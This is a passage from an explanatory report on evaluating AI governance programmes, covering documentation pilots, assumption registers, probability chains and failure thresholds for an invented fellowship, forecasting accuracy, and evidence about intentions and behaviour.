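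Tanjaya (2024), in *Documentation for Better Transparency*, compared this pilot with two later ones, at the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office and at Intuit, a large financial software company. Participants chose their main difficulties from a list of nine. In all three pilots, they often chose keeping documentation up to date, and they rated the time required as high and the money required as low. Someone at the start-up, Biologit, said its processes didn't make clear when to create or update a document, so people often wrote them long after a release. Saeri's guess about chaotic release cycles therefore seems right. Privacy rules, which he also imagined as an obstacle, were not among the top three difficulties in any of the pilots.

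These organisations had all chosen to work on their documentation, so we can learn little from the pilots about firms that don't want to. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners from technology giants, smaller AI companies and consultancies, and found that motivation was one of the most common problems. One founder called documentation a "luxury". Engineers said it didn't count towards promotion, and a start-up's technology chief expected the board to prefer another data scientist to a risk manager. Some clients told consultants not to prioritise it. Everyone in the study already worked on documentation in some way, so indifference is probably more common elsewhere.

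The interviewees' more promising remedies mostly made documentation part of normal work. Some firms required it before the pre-launch review, and others made it a project deliverable. A non-profit can't impose either requirement, so it would need an ally inside the firm. ABOUT ML's theory of change, in Partnership on AI's *1.1.4 Who Is This Project For?*, begins with such allies, "individual champions" who get their organisations to invest in documentation. It therefore assumes that these champions have some influence over budgets, which the start-up's technology chief apparently lacked.

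Even a complete audit trail has no effect until someone uses it. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) analysed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies of how people use them. They found many of the same obstacles, including weak incentives and poor communication between teams. A related report by their employer, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), found mixed empirical support for the ways documentation is supposed to improve governance, though CDT still thinks better design could help. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees said that clients are more likely to call technical support than to read the documents first. Auditors may be more diligent, since reading is their job, but the theory still has to include them as actors with their own capability, opportunity and motivation.

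### Keeping a register of assumptions

Organisers tend to forget assumptions raised in a planning meeting unless somebody writes them down. A register is a table that records each assumption, the evidence so far, who would know whether it is true, and what follows if it is false. Here is how the imagined non-profit might fill in its register after reading the research above.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Who would know | If it is false |
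|---|---|---|---|
| Teams don't know how to document their models | Mixed: Biologit's team had already written a lot, but some engineers struggle to write for non-technical readers | Engineers and technical writers | Training will change little, so spend the money on something else |
| Teams have time to keep the records up to date | Poor: time and upkeep were problems in all three pilots | Team leads | The records will be out of date unless the firm builds them into its release process |
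| Firms will keep records without a legal duty to | Weak: some do, but interviewees described little incentive | Executives, and customers who could demand records | A voluntary scheme will attract only firms that are already keen |
| Privacy law allows records detailed enough for an audit | None yet | A privacy lawyer | Change what the teams record |
| Auditors will read the records and report what they find | Mixed for documentation in general | Auditors and their clients | The audit trail makes no difference to safety |

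Each row needs a statement that could prove false. "Firms value transparency" is too vague, because almost any firm would agree with it. "Team leads will postpone a release to finish the records" is better, because team leads can describe what they did last time. Keeping to one condition per row also helps. If a row says "Teams have the time and skills to document their work", teams may have one but not the other, and a lack of time needs a different remedy from a lack of skills.

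The evidence column should distinguish what people have found from what the organisers believe, as ERA's list of assumptions did fairly well. The column listing who would know whether an assumption holds is easy to neglect, but it gives the organisers someone to contact when they have doubts. That person is often outside the programme, and quite often nobody has asked them.

The last column helps the non-profit decide what to check first. It should start with assumptions that have weak evidence and would make the plan fail if they were false, such as the one about auditors. It can also check an assumption early if doing so takes very little time or money. For example, it might reasonably pay for an hour of a privacy lawyer's time before it spends months interviewing engineers.

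The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in December 2024, similarly says that government evaluators should set out the assumptions behind a programme and the strength of the evidence for each. Where the evidence for a key assumption is limited, they should gather more as part of the evaluation. The guidance covers AI systems that central government and public services use, such as a chatbot on a government website. It doesn't cover fellowships or rules for AI companies, but this advice transfers easily to them.

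The guidance also recommends consulting the people who build and use a system, possibly through a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume that the programme has failed and suggest plausible reasons. For the invented fellowship, the organisers could ask a few hiring managers and former fellows to imagine that it is December and nobody has found a policy job. Someone might suggest that offices had already filled their posts in the spring. The organisers could then add the assumption "Offices recruit policy staff between June and December" to the register and check it against last year's job advertisements.

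### Is COM-B too individual?

A register of people's skills and motives may miss the institutions around them. Gill Westhorp, an evaluation theorist whom Thorpe quotes, argues that the causal properties of a system are "not solely reducible to the decision-making of people" within it. She thinks causes operate at several levels, from the physical to the institutional, and work downwards as well as upwards. She is criticising explanations based on individuals in general rather than COM-B in particular, but her objection clearly applies to COM-B. Every engineer at an AI company might be able and willing to test a model for another month, and the company might still release it because a rival is about to release its own.

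Michie and colleagues partly anticipated this. Their model gives equal status to the individual, the group and the environment, and they list seven kinds of policy that can support an intervention, including legislation and taxation. The model defines "opportunity" as everything outside a person that makes a behaviour possible or prompts it, so pressure from a rival would count as a lack of opportunity for the engineers, and perhaps as a motive for the executives.

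Thorpe offers a more practical reply, arguing that although firms are composite actors, what they do still results from the coordinated actions of people inside them. Her framework keeps COM-B for the firm and adds two levels around it, one for networks and industry bodies and another for national institutions and markets. Applying it to GRAISEA highlighted the Vietnamese government's decision to include responsible business practices in its national shrimp strategy, which the evaluation's own diagram had barely shown. However, Thorpe was rearranging evidence that the evaluators had already collected, so the exercise doesn't establish that the extra levels would help someone plan a programme.

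The reply works as long as the analyst already understands the institution. COM-B can classify competition between AI companies as "opportunity", but that doesn't explain why the competition persists or what would weaken it. If each company would wait provided the others did too, the remedy is an agreement or law that binds them all, and working with one company's engineers won't produce it. Similarly, a bill with majority support can die because a committee chair never schedules a vote. COM-B can help explain the chair's behaviour, but the analyst needs to know the legislature's rules to identify the chair as the person to study. It is therefore better to work out who can block or compel whom before assessing each person's capability, opportunity and motivation.

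## Predicting each step and deciding what would count as failure

The chain for the invented fellowship sets out who has to do what and by when, but it doesn't yet include the probability of each step. These probabilities are useful because even if each step is likely, the whole chain can easily be unlikely.

### Multiplying the steps

A chain succeeds only if every step does. Its probability is therefore the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. For three steps A, B and C:

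P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the fellowship doubles its intake to 40. The table below shows the organisers' guesses for each step, and each guess applies only to people who got through all the earlier steps.

| Step | Probability | Fellows left |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the seminar | 0.95 | 38.0 |
| Applies for a policy post | 0.7 | 26.6 |
| Gets a post | 0.5 | 13.3 |
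| Would not have entered the field anyway | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Employer would not have found someone as good | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The organisers could truthfully report that about 13 fellows find posts, but the fellowship adds only 1.6 people to the field. The other fellows would have entered the field without help, or they took posts that someone equally good would have filled (displacement). If the fellowship costs $1 million, that is about $75,000 per placement but $630,000 per net addition.

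The last two rows are cruder than the others because they treat a matter of degree as yes or no. They count a fellow who would have found the same post a year later as zero, although the extra year may have some value. The calculation also leaves out what people do once they have the job. If a quarter of the added people do work that leads an official to act within two years, the organisers should expect 0.4 such cases from the whole intake.

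### Which figure to check first

All five figures are guesses, so it helps to vary them one at a time and see how much the answer moves.

| Figure | Guess | Plausible range | Net additions across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Applies | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Gets a post | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Would not have entered anyway | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
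| Employer would not have found someone as good | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 3.2 |

Because the calculation multiplies the figures, a range's effect on the result depends on the ratio between its two ends rather than the difference. Raising the application rate from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the result by 29 per cent. An equal rise from 0.1 to 0.3, at any step, would triple it.

A figure is only worth checking if the answer could change what someone does, so the size of the swing isn't quite enough to settle which figure to check first. Suppose a funder will pay up to $500,000 per net addition, so that the fellowship needs two. Improving the completion rate alone can't achieve that, since even a perfect rate gives only 1.7, and more applications would barely reach two. Either of the last two figures could put the fellowship well above two or far below it, and the organisers probably know least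 about them. They could start by asking hiring managers who the runner-up was for each of the last few posts and how good that person was.

The organisers should also state how uncertain the overall estimate is. The fellowship adds 0.05 people if every figure is at the bottom of its range, and 12 if every figure is at the top. All five guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but "1.6" still sounds far more precise than it is.

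### Steps that depend on one another

The formula works for any chain, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The usual mistake is to use a rate for a different group of people.

For example, the organisers might ask all 40 fellows at the start whether they would have entered AI policy without the fellowship. Those who would have are probably the ones offices most want to hire. On the figures above, about 9 of the 13 fellows who got posts would have entered without the fellowship. If none of the other 27 would have, then 77 per cent of the whole intake would not have entered without it, compared with 30 per cent of those who found posts. Even if every fellow answers the survey accurately, an organiser who multiplies 13.3 placements by 0.77 and then by 0.4 gets 4.1 net additions, more than twice the right answer.

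Fellows' results can also depend on one another. If each fellow's result is independent, the number of placements will fall between 8 and 19 about 95 per cent of the time. But a hiring freeze affects every fellow at once. Suppose that offices hire 80 per cent of the fellows who apply in a good year and 20 per cent in a bad one, and that both kinds of year are equally common. The average is still 13 placements, but the number in any one year will usually be about 21 or about 5.

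A conversion rate borrowed from another place can also mislead because local conditions differ. *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams, 2018) describes how Zimbabwe's government and the World Health Organization relied on extensive, rigorous evidence when they chose the HIV drug efavirenz. But a genetic variant that interacts badly with the drug is common in Zimbabwe, and a significant fraction of patients suffered disastrous effects. Zimbabwean scientists had already identified the variant. An organiser who takes a hiring rate from a fellowship in Washington should ask local offices how they hire.

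### The falsifiable logic model

Once the predictions for each step have numbers and dates, they can be shown to be wrong while the programme is still running. The evaluation researchers Epstein and Klerman proposed using them this way in *When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation?* (2012). They started from the finding that many plausible programmes have small effects or none when tested rigorously, usually in a randomised trial. Programmes that pass one trial often fail the next, when more people or places take part.

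Epstein and Klerman partly blamed the rush to run trials for programmes' failure to show an impact. They suggested first checking participants' progress against a "more falsifiable" version of the programme's logic model. An ordinary logic model for the fellowship contains a box labelled "fellows in policy posts". A falsifiable one replaces it with "at least 10 of the 40 fellows start a policy post by 31 December". If participants fall short at a step the theory needs, the funder can put off the trial. Their examples suggested that funders could use this check to identify many programmes that are unlikely to show an impact, without the cost and delay of a trial.

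Here is a version for the fellowship. If the organisers' guesses are right and the fellows' results are independent, the fellowship has at least a 90 per cent chance of meeting each threshold.

| Intermediate outcome | Date | Expected | Threshold | If the fellowship misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows complete the seminar | 31 May | 38 | 36 | Ask those who left why they did |
| Fellows apply for a policy post | 31 August | 27 | 23 | Ask the rest what is stopping them, and check for vacancies |
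| Fellows start a policy post | 31 December | 13 | 10 | Postpone the trial and interview hiring managers |

Checking whether offices hire people from the fellowship at all before starting a trial could save years of work. On the guesses above, about 33 per cent of fellows find a post, compared with 23 per cent who would have done so anyway. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and it would take eight years to recruit that many fellows.

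This kind of check is easier to run because it needs no comparison group, but without one it can only rule programmes out. Thirteen placements could include four fellows who needed the fellowship to find a post, or none. The check can also rule out a good programme in a bad year. During a hiring freeze, six placements might be an excellent result if only one fellow would have found a post unaided. The organisers could allow for this by writing down beforehand that the threshold falls if, say, advertised posts drop by a third. If they chose the allowance after seeing the results, they could lower the threshold to excuse a failure.

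Other evaluators recommend similar preliminary checks. *Evaluability assessment to improve public health programs* describes a check that can identify programmes unlikely to work in their current form, so that planners can change the activities or set a more realistic objective. The Harvard Center on the Developing Child's *Choose an evaluation design* recommends a pilot before any later-stage study, to see whether the programme's target outcomes are moving in the expected direction. The National Research Council's *Improving Evaluation of Anticrime Programs* (2005) lists four preconditions for an impact evaluation: a well-defined programme, reliable outcome data, a design that can separate the programme's effects from other influences, and enough money. Separating effects from other influences would often be hard for AI governance programmes.

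### How much to learn from a pass or a miss

Luck can make a programme with a good theory miss a threshold or one with a bad theory meet it. How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on how often each happens.

Suppose the threshold is ten placements and the organisers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their theory is right. If it is right, offices value the training and hire half of the fellows who apply, and the fellowship will meet the threshold about 90 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, offices hire only about 31 per cent of the fellows who apply, but the fellowship will still meet the threshold about 30 per cent of the time.

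Now imagine 200 such fellowships, of which 100 have the right theory. Ninety of these pass, along with 30 of the others, so 90 of the 120 that pass have the right theory. A pass therefore raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. Eighty fellowships miss the threshold, and only ten of them have the right theory, so a miss lowers the probability to 12.5 per cent. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is:

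P(right given pass) = P(pass given right) × P(right) ÷ P(pass)

Other thresholds would give quite different results.

| Threshold | Met if the theory is right | Met if it is wrong | Belief after a pass | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 placements | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| At least 13 placements | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| At least 36 fellows complete | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

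The last row shows a kind of target that programmes often report. Fellows finish the seminar whether or not offices want to hire them, so meeting this target is no evidence about hiring. Heino (2017), in *The scientific foundation of intervention evaluation*, makes the same point using an idea from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to make predictions whose success would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false.

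If the threshold were set at the expected number, 13, a fellowship with the right theory would fail 40 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold makes a pass stronger evidence for the theory but a miss weaker evidence against it, so the choice should depend on which mistake would be worse. A funder deciding whether to pay for a trial may prefer the lower threshold, because a good programme will rarely miss it, while one deciding whether to open the fellowship in five more countries may want the higher one.

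The threshold helps people stick to a decision, but a pass or fail result leaves out some of the evidence, so the organisers should also record the number of placements. Exactly ten placements counts as a pass, but that result is more likely if the theory is wrong than if it is right, so it should lower the probability that the theory is right from 50 to about 40 per cent.

The starting probability also matters, and 50 per cent may be too high. Liebman (2024) writes in *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* that rigorous evaluations of social programmes almost always fail to find meaningful impacts. He cites the sociologist Peter Rossi's "iron law" that the expected effect in any new assessment of a large social programme is zero. If the starting probability is 20 per cent, a pass at ten placements raises it only to 43 per cent, and a miss lowers it to about 3 per cent.

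The 90 and 30 per cent figures are also guesses, based on the assumption that fellows' results are independent. If occasional hiring freezes reduce these figures to 75 and 25 per cent, a miss lowers the probability from 50 to 25 per cent, rather than to 12.5 per cent.

### How well people predict results

All of this depends on people making reasonable guesses about what a programme will do. Researchers have tested whether they can.

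In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment that tested different ways of motivating people across 15 treatments. The experts' average forecast correlated strongly with the results, at 0.77. Individual experts did much worse, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of forecasters. An organiser who asks only one respected adviser therefore loses most of the benefit of averaging forecasts.

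In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions of their findings. They had results for 66 of these projects. The average forecast was again a good guide, but forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments. Expertise in a project's field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The platform's organisers add that averaging even a small crowd of forecasts helps. DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. For the fellowship, this could mean asking eight people separately for each probability, averaging their answers and moving the average some way towards what similar programmes have achieved.

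Expertise is even less useful for predicting broad trends. In the two tournaments reported in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, social scientists forecast things like political polarisation and life satisfaction month by month. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that assumed the historical average would continue. The organisers could reasonably start with last June's number when predicting how many policy jobs will be open next June.

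AI models can now give a second opinion on predictions for little money. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of studies, almost all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. If about a quarter of people would find a job anyway, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is roughly two percentage points in the share who find one.

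The models' uncertainty ranges were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80 per cent ranges contained between 75 and 83 per cent of the results. The main reason for caution is that Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans. The models tended to predict better when the plan was longer, so a fellowship described in two paragraphs on a website would be harder to predict.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) uses a less direct method. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments, then estimated 469 effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. A critique, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), objects to treating realistic-looking simulations as evidence of this ability. The objection doesn't apply to Vivalt's test, because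 she asked for the effects directly and compared them with the results.

Funders' forecasts are closer to what an AI governance programme needs, because they cover questions such as whether a grantee will hire someone by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 scored predictions by staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, only somewhat better than always saying 50 per cent.

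Staff's probabilities were mostly about right, in that events they considered 60 per cent likely happened roughly 60 per cent of the time. But events they were more than 90 per cent sure of happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such predictions. Staff were less good at telling which grants would succeed. According to a colleague Prieto cites, this is because doing so takes research, and staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, so the true record may be worse.

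GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at a charity evaluator. Of the 660 forecasts its researchers made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had resolved. Researchers were slightly too optimistic about outcomes they considered likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they considered unlikely. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take. Organisers who expect every fellow to have a job by December may want to check how long the previous group took to find work.

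Forecasting gets much harder towards the end of the chain. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for early events that would change estimates of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. For each suggested event, an interviewee estimated how likely extinction would be if the event happened. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters rate them.

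Their measure, the value of information, is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their belief. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. An event scores low if it would change the belief greatly but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't affect the belief. The same reasoning applies to a fellowship's assumptions.

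Even the best question McCaslin and colleagues found, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and an ineffectual response, would resolve only about 6 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The number of fellows in policy posts would surely resolve far less. The study used few forecasters, some of whom made very quick judgements, and nobody will know until 2030 at the earliest whether the forecasters will change their minds as they predicted. But the result suggests that organisers should focus on forecasting the steps near the programme.

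### What to settle in advance

A prediction is useful only if people can later agree whether it came true. Five things need settling before the results come in.

| What to settle | Loose version | Version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fellows move into impactful roles | A fellow starts a paid post with at least half its hours on AI policy, in a legislator's office, a ministry or a safety organisation |
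| Denominator | Fellows who answered the survey | All 40 people who started, including those who dropped out |
| Date | After the fellowship | By 31 December |
| Threshold | A good share of fellows | At least 10 |
| Decision | The organisers will learn from the results | Below 10, they postpone the trial and interview a dozen hiring managers before admitting anyone else |

Even careful researchers find it hard to define outcomes precisely. Vivalt used AI models to draw 14,103 forecasting questions from the plans behind 39 papers, but could match only 5,307 to a result in the papers. One of the predictions Prieto lists is a 70 per cent chance that a project would identify "~100 geographically diverse advocates and groups". Whoever scored it might have had to decide whether 85 was close enough to 100 and what counted as geographically diverse. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range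 Forecasting?*, found that forecasts of ten years or more are often too vague to judge.

A placement rate depends on who is counted in the denominator. Thirteen placements can be accurately reported as half of the fellows who applied for posts or about a third of those who started. Missing answers add more uncertainty. The National Research Council gives the example of a survey of 100 people about illegal drugs, in which 25 don't reply and 19 of the rest admit to using them. The rate among those who replied is 25 per cent, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. Similarly, if 30 of the 40 fellows answer the organisers' survey and eight of them have posts, the fellowship could have anywhere from 8 to 18 placements. That range includes both clear failure and clear success, so the organisers would need to track down the other ten fellows.

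A forecast's date is useful only if the data needed to score it will exist by then. In January 2022, GiveWell put a 60 per cent chance on a water programme reaching a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023. That April, it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. In its template, Open Philanthropy asks staff for a calendar date rather than "in one year", which avoids disputes about when the year began.

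People most often leave out the decision, probably because it is uncomfortable. If the organisers would run the fellowship again whatever the result, the threshold serves no purpose. Limiting the number of thresholds with serious consequences also helps. The fellowship has three, and even if the theory is right, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 24 per cent. The organisers might investigate if the fellowship misses either of the first two, and stop the fellowship only if it misses the third.

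Someone outside the programme should hold a dated copy of the predictions and failure criteria and score the results against them. Prieto worries that staff who score their own predictions may read ambiguous ones in their own favour, possibly without noticing. Fellowship organisers have even more reason to do this, since their salaries may depend on the results.

### Working out what failed

Suppose that in December the organisers can find only six fellows in policy posts. Offices may not want people with this training, but the prediction also depended on other assumptions. Heino gives a formula in which a programme's theory predicts a result only together with background theories, accurate instruments, delivery as planned and no outside interference. If the result doesn't appear, the theory or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but logic alone can't establish which.

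The old distinction between failures of delivery and failures of theory is incomplete, because the measurement can fail too. The earlier steps in the chain usually help to tell the three apart. Each row below ends with the same result, six fellows known to be in posts.

| What the organisers find | Most likely failure | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the seminars were cancelled, and 18 fellows left | Delivery | Run the seminar properly before judging the theory |
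| 38 fellows finished and 27 applied, but managers rejected most of them for lack of government experience | Theory | Change how the fellowship is meant to get people hired, or stop |
| 38 fellows finished and 27 applied, but only 15 replied to the December survey | Measurement | Find out where the other 25 work |

In practice, a failure of theory can look like a failure of delivery. Fellows may leave because they have noticed that nobody is hiring, for example, and the organisers would have to ask them to find out. The organisers will also be tempted to blame delivery, since they can then keep the theory and need only more money or better staff. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what counts as adequate delivery, such as at least 36 fellows finishing and every seminar taking place. If the programme meets that standard, they can't later blame its failure on delivery.

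The EEF warns that a faulty method can also produce false positives. In Heino's example, people in a trial wear activity trackers. If wearing a tracker makes people more active, especially those in the programme, the programme will seem to work when it doesn't. Similarly, a fellow who knows the organisers are hoping for good news may describe an ordinary legal job as AI policy. A prediction that is met therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as one that is missed, though organisers are much less likely to check it for measurement errors.

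### Refine or abandon

When a programme misses its threshold, the organisers can change it or close it. Epstein and Klerman (2016) point out in *On the "When" of Social Experiments* that their earlier proposal did not say which to choose. They compare several views on this question with the experience of one grantee of the Social Innovation Fund, an American government programme.

Refining makes most sense when the failure is specific and somebody knows how to fix it. If offices fill their posts in spring and the seminar ends in May, the organisers can move the seminar to the autumn. But if hiring managers want people who have worked in government, a better reading list won't help. The organisers would need a different programme, such as paid placements inside ministries, and should judge it using a new theory with its own probabilities. If, by the earlier calculation, the fellowship would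 add too few people even with the broken step repaired, there is little point in repairing it.

Repeated refining also gives a programme with the wrong theory more chances to pass. A fellowship with the wrong theory has a 30 per cent chance of reaching ten placements in any one year. If the organisers make small changes after each miss, and the changes have no effect, it has a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once in three years. If it passes after a miss, they will probably credit the latest change. But after one miss the probability that the theory is right is 12.5 per cent, and a pass the next year raises it only to 30 per cent. Someone who ignored the miss would put it at 75 per cent.

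The organisers can guard against this by deciding at the start how many attempts they will make. A reasonable rule would allow one revision and require them to name the step they are changing and predict how its conversion rate will move. If the seminar moves to the autumn, for instance, they might predict that offices will hire half of the fellows who apply, up from a fifth. If the rate stays at a fifth, they close the fellowship. Staff who are about to lose their jobs will usually find a reason to try again, so a funder could make this rule easier to accept by agreeing to pay them for a few months after a closure.

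## Measuring what people do and why

The threshold "at least 10 fellows start a policy post by 31 December" is useful only if the organisers can find out how many did. They could check staff lists, or ask employers or the fellows. They could also ask the fellows in May whether they plan to apply, which is easier but much less informative.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence that somebody took a particular action, with the strongest first.

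| Evidence | AI governance example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the act | A version history shows that a team updated its model's documentation a week before release | That the act happened, and when | Why it happened, or whether the content is accurate |
| Observation by others | An auditor asks for the records of five models and notes which ones the team can produce | How well people did it | What they do when nobody is watching |
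| Dated self-report | A former fellow says she briefed a legislator on 4 March | Acts that leave no accessible record | Whether she remembers correctly or is exaggerating |
| Stated intention | An official says he will put a testing requirement in his next draft | Who is willing at the moment | Whether he will do it |
| Attitude | Engineers agree that documentation makes AI safer | Whether they still need persuading | Whether they will write any |
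| Satisfaction | Participants would recommend a course on AI policy to a friend | Whether they liked it | Whether they learned anything or acted on it |

The same fact can be stronger evidence for one step than for another. A signature on an open letter is a record that someone signed, but if the next step is for the signatory to vote for a law, the signature is only evidence of their attitude.

Records are often easy to collect because computers already keep them. For example, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits. A survey asking developers whether they write good documentation would probably have given more favourable results.

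Self-reports are more useful when they concern a particular occasion. "Did you update the documentation before your last release?" is better than "Do you keep your documentation up to date?", because engineers may answer the second question by describing their good habits. Evaluators can also check some of the answers. If 30 engineers say they updated the documentation and the version history confirms only 21, similar claims from teams without a version history deserve some scepticism.

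### Satisfied farmers who learned nothing

A Kenyan trial shows how misleading satisfaction can be. Root Capital, which lends to and advises farming businesses, sends farmers advice by text message and automated phone call. Several evaluations had found that this service improved Rwandan coffee farmers' knowledge and practices. *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026) describes what happened when Root Capital extended the service to Kenyan macadamia farmers in 2024.

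The donor wanted to measure how farmers perceived the service, and Root Capital added a randomised trial. Most farmers surveyed said they would recommend the service to family or friends. But the trial found no significant improvement in farmers' knowledge of good farming practices, and Root Capital dropped the expansion.

Only 9 per cent of the more than 6,000 registered farmers answered the final survey, so the favourable answers may have come from a small, keen minority. Only 6 per cent recalled receiving any training materials. The failure may therefore have been partly in delivery, and farmers who noticed the advice might have learned more from it. The trial was still the right guide to whether to expand the service as it stood, because it counted everyone offered the service. It tested only farmers' knowledge, so even a good result would not have shown whether anyone farmed differently.

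Satisfaction is still worth measuring for some steps, because fellows who hate a seminar will leave it, and those who enjoy it may send their friends the next year.

### From intention to behaviour

Intentions are better evidence than satisfaction, but people often don't carry them out. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 randomised experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intention to do something. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. The average person in the treatment group therefore had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

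Later reviews found that treatments changed intentions more than behaviour, but they differ on how much more. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) cites a review of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, and another of 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, in which they rose by 0.64 and 0.41. Both reviews covered only treatments that had changed intentions, so a programme that hasn't been shown to do so is likely to change behaviour less.

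Behaviour can also change without a change in intention. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which intentions changed by only 0.07 but behaviour rose by 0.20. The treatments may have worked in another way, for instance by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour.

Conner and Norman's figures also support ranking intention above attitude. Intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies, and attitudes at 0.30 across 426. The difference is modest, and changing attitudes can change behaviour. In 87 interventions that improved attitudes by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, behaviour improved by an average of 0.38.

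Intentions predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time and 0.27 among those with less stable intentions. Intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with another one. For example, an engineer who intends to document her model usually also intends to release it on time, and the two can conflict. A programme that has to rely on intentions could ask about them twice, a month apart, and put little weight on those that change.

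Most of this research is about things like exercise and diet, which people can largely manage by themselves. An official who intends to propose a law needs colleagues to agree, so the gap may well be wider in AI governance.

### Does a code of ethics change developers' decisions?

AI companies and professional bodies often publish principles in the hope that staff will act on them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested one such code, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional association.

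Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

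One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 were willing to write software that evades tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see the code.

The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real reduction of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested a detailed code against a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not decisions at work. But choosing the ethical answer in a questionnaire carries no risk, so a code that doesn't change even that choice seems unlikely to make an engineer defy her manager.

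More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the software. But students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may have differed from the others in other ways. It would be easy to test whether teaching real cases works better than handing out a code of ethics.

### Which influences are worth targeting

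It helps to know which causes of behaviour a programme can usefully change before measuring why people act. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) brings together meta-analyses from health, the environment, work and other areas, and reports the average effect of targeting each influence as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of acting double. If 20 per cent of people would act anyway (odds of 1 to 4), the odds become 2 to 4 and 33 per cent act.

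The table gives most of their results. This report adds the documentation examples and the last column, which assumes that 20 per cent of teams would document their models anyway.

| Target | Documentation example | Average odds ratio | Share who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Software that fills in most of the record | 4.89 | 55% |
| Habits | The same slot for documentation every week | 2.65 | 40% |
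| Social support | A colleague who helps with the first few records | 2.53 | 39% |
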